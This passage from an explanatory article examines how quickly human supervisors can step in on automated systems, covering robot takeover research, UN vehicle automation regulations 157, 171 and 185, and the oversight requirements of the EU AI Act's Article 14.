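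The probabilistic approach fits the evidence on human timing better, but it needs a hazard rate, and the right value varies with the person, the task and their trust in the robot. A robot that overestimates its supervisor's readiness to act will take silence as stronger evidence of approval than it is, though the error is smaller than if it equated silence with approval.

Ma and colleagues' system, AURA, reduces the need for interventions instead of modelling when they happen. It steers small wheeled robots along city pavements. When a robot meets a situation it can't handle, a person can type an instruction, draw a path on the camera image or indicate a speed and direction with an arrow. The robot then carries out the instruction without the person having to control every movement with a joystick. Ma and colleagues trained the system on 50 hours of recordings of people driving such robots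 remotely, along with other data. Under similar conditions for taking over, AURA reduced the frequency of takeovers by more than 44 percent.

Fewer takeovers mean less work for the supervisor, but the number of takeovers does not show how many necessary interventions were late or missed. The hazard-detection experiment cited by the NTSB suggests that problems may be harder to catch when they are rarer. AURA's division of labour should make late guidance less harmful, at least while the robot can still follow the pavement and avoid obstacles as it waits.

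### What the rules assume

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive a car on suitable roads and allow the driver to do something else. When the driver must take over, the system issues a *transition demand*, the regulation's term for a takeover request, and switches off any entertainment on the car's screens. If the driver does not respond, the car begins stopping, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the demand, though it may begin at once after a severe failure.

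With a median response of 2 seconds, about 1 driver in 1,600 would not start to respond within 10 seconds if σ were 0.5, and about 1 in 45 if it were 0.8. To allow for drivers who do not respond in time, the regulation requires the demand for a foreseeable event, such as the end of a suitable stretch of motorway, to come early enough for the car to stop by itself beforehand. At 130 kilometres per hour, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 metres per second squared, so the demand has to come more than half a kilometre before the event.

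The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available. The car must warn the driver after at most 30 seconds without enough signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate movement. If the warning has no effect, the car must issue a transition demand within 15 seconds. A driver who falls asleep could therefore remain unresponsive for almost a minute before the car begins to stop, and the car has to drive safely throughout. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among the rules that a UN forum might amend in June 2026, so these details may have changed.

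UN Regulation 171 covers driver control assistance systems such as BlueCruise, which help with the driving but leave the driver responsible. Because the driver is the fallback, a late control onset can lead directly to a crash.

At the same June session, the forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the new UN regulation as No. 185 and records late changes to its fallback requirements. In its response, *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, argues that responsibility should not pass to the user while the system is driving. It also says regulators should not underestimate the demands of supervising automation, which fits the experimental evidence.

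Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it safely. High-risk systems include some that help run road traffic or electricity supplies, and some that screen job applicants. Cars and aircraft come under their own product laws, so Article 14 does not apply to them directly, but the EU must take the article's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws.

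These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain products that have their own safety laws, such as lifts.

Article 14 does not specify how much time an overseer must have to intervene or how often an overseer may intervene too late. It requires oversight that matches the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Providers may use a calculation like the NRC's to meet this requirement, but they do not have to. A provider could install a fully working stop button on a system that does its damage before anyone is likely to press it.

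The Act avoids the problem of timing for one use, the remote identification of people from biometric data such as faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control. If those people are slow or distracted, action is delayed because it requires their confirmation.
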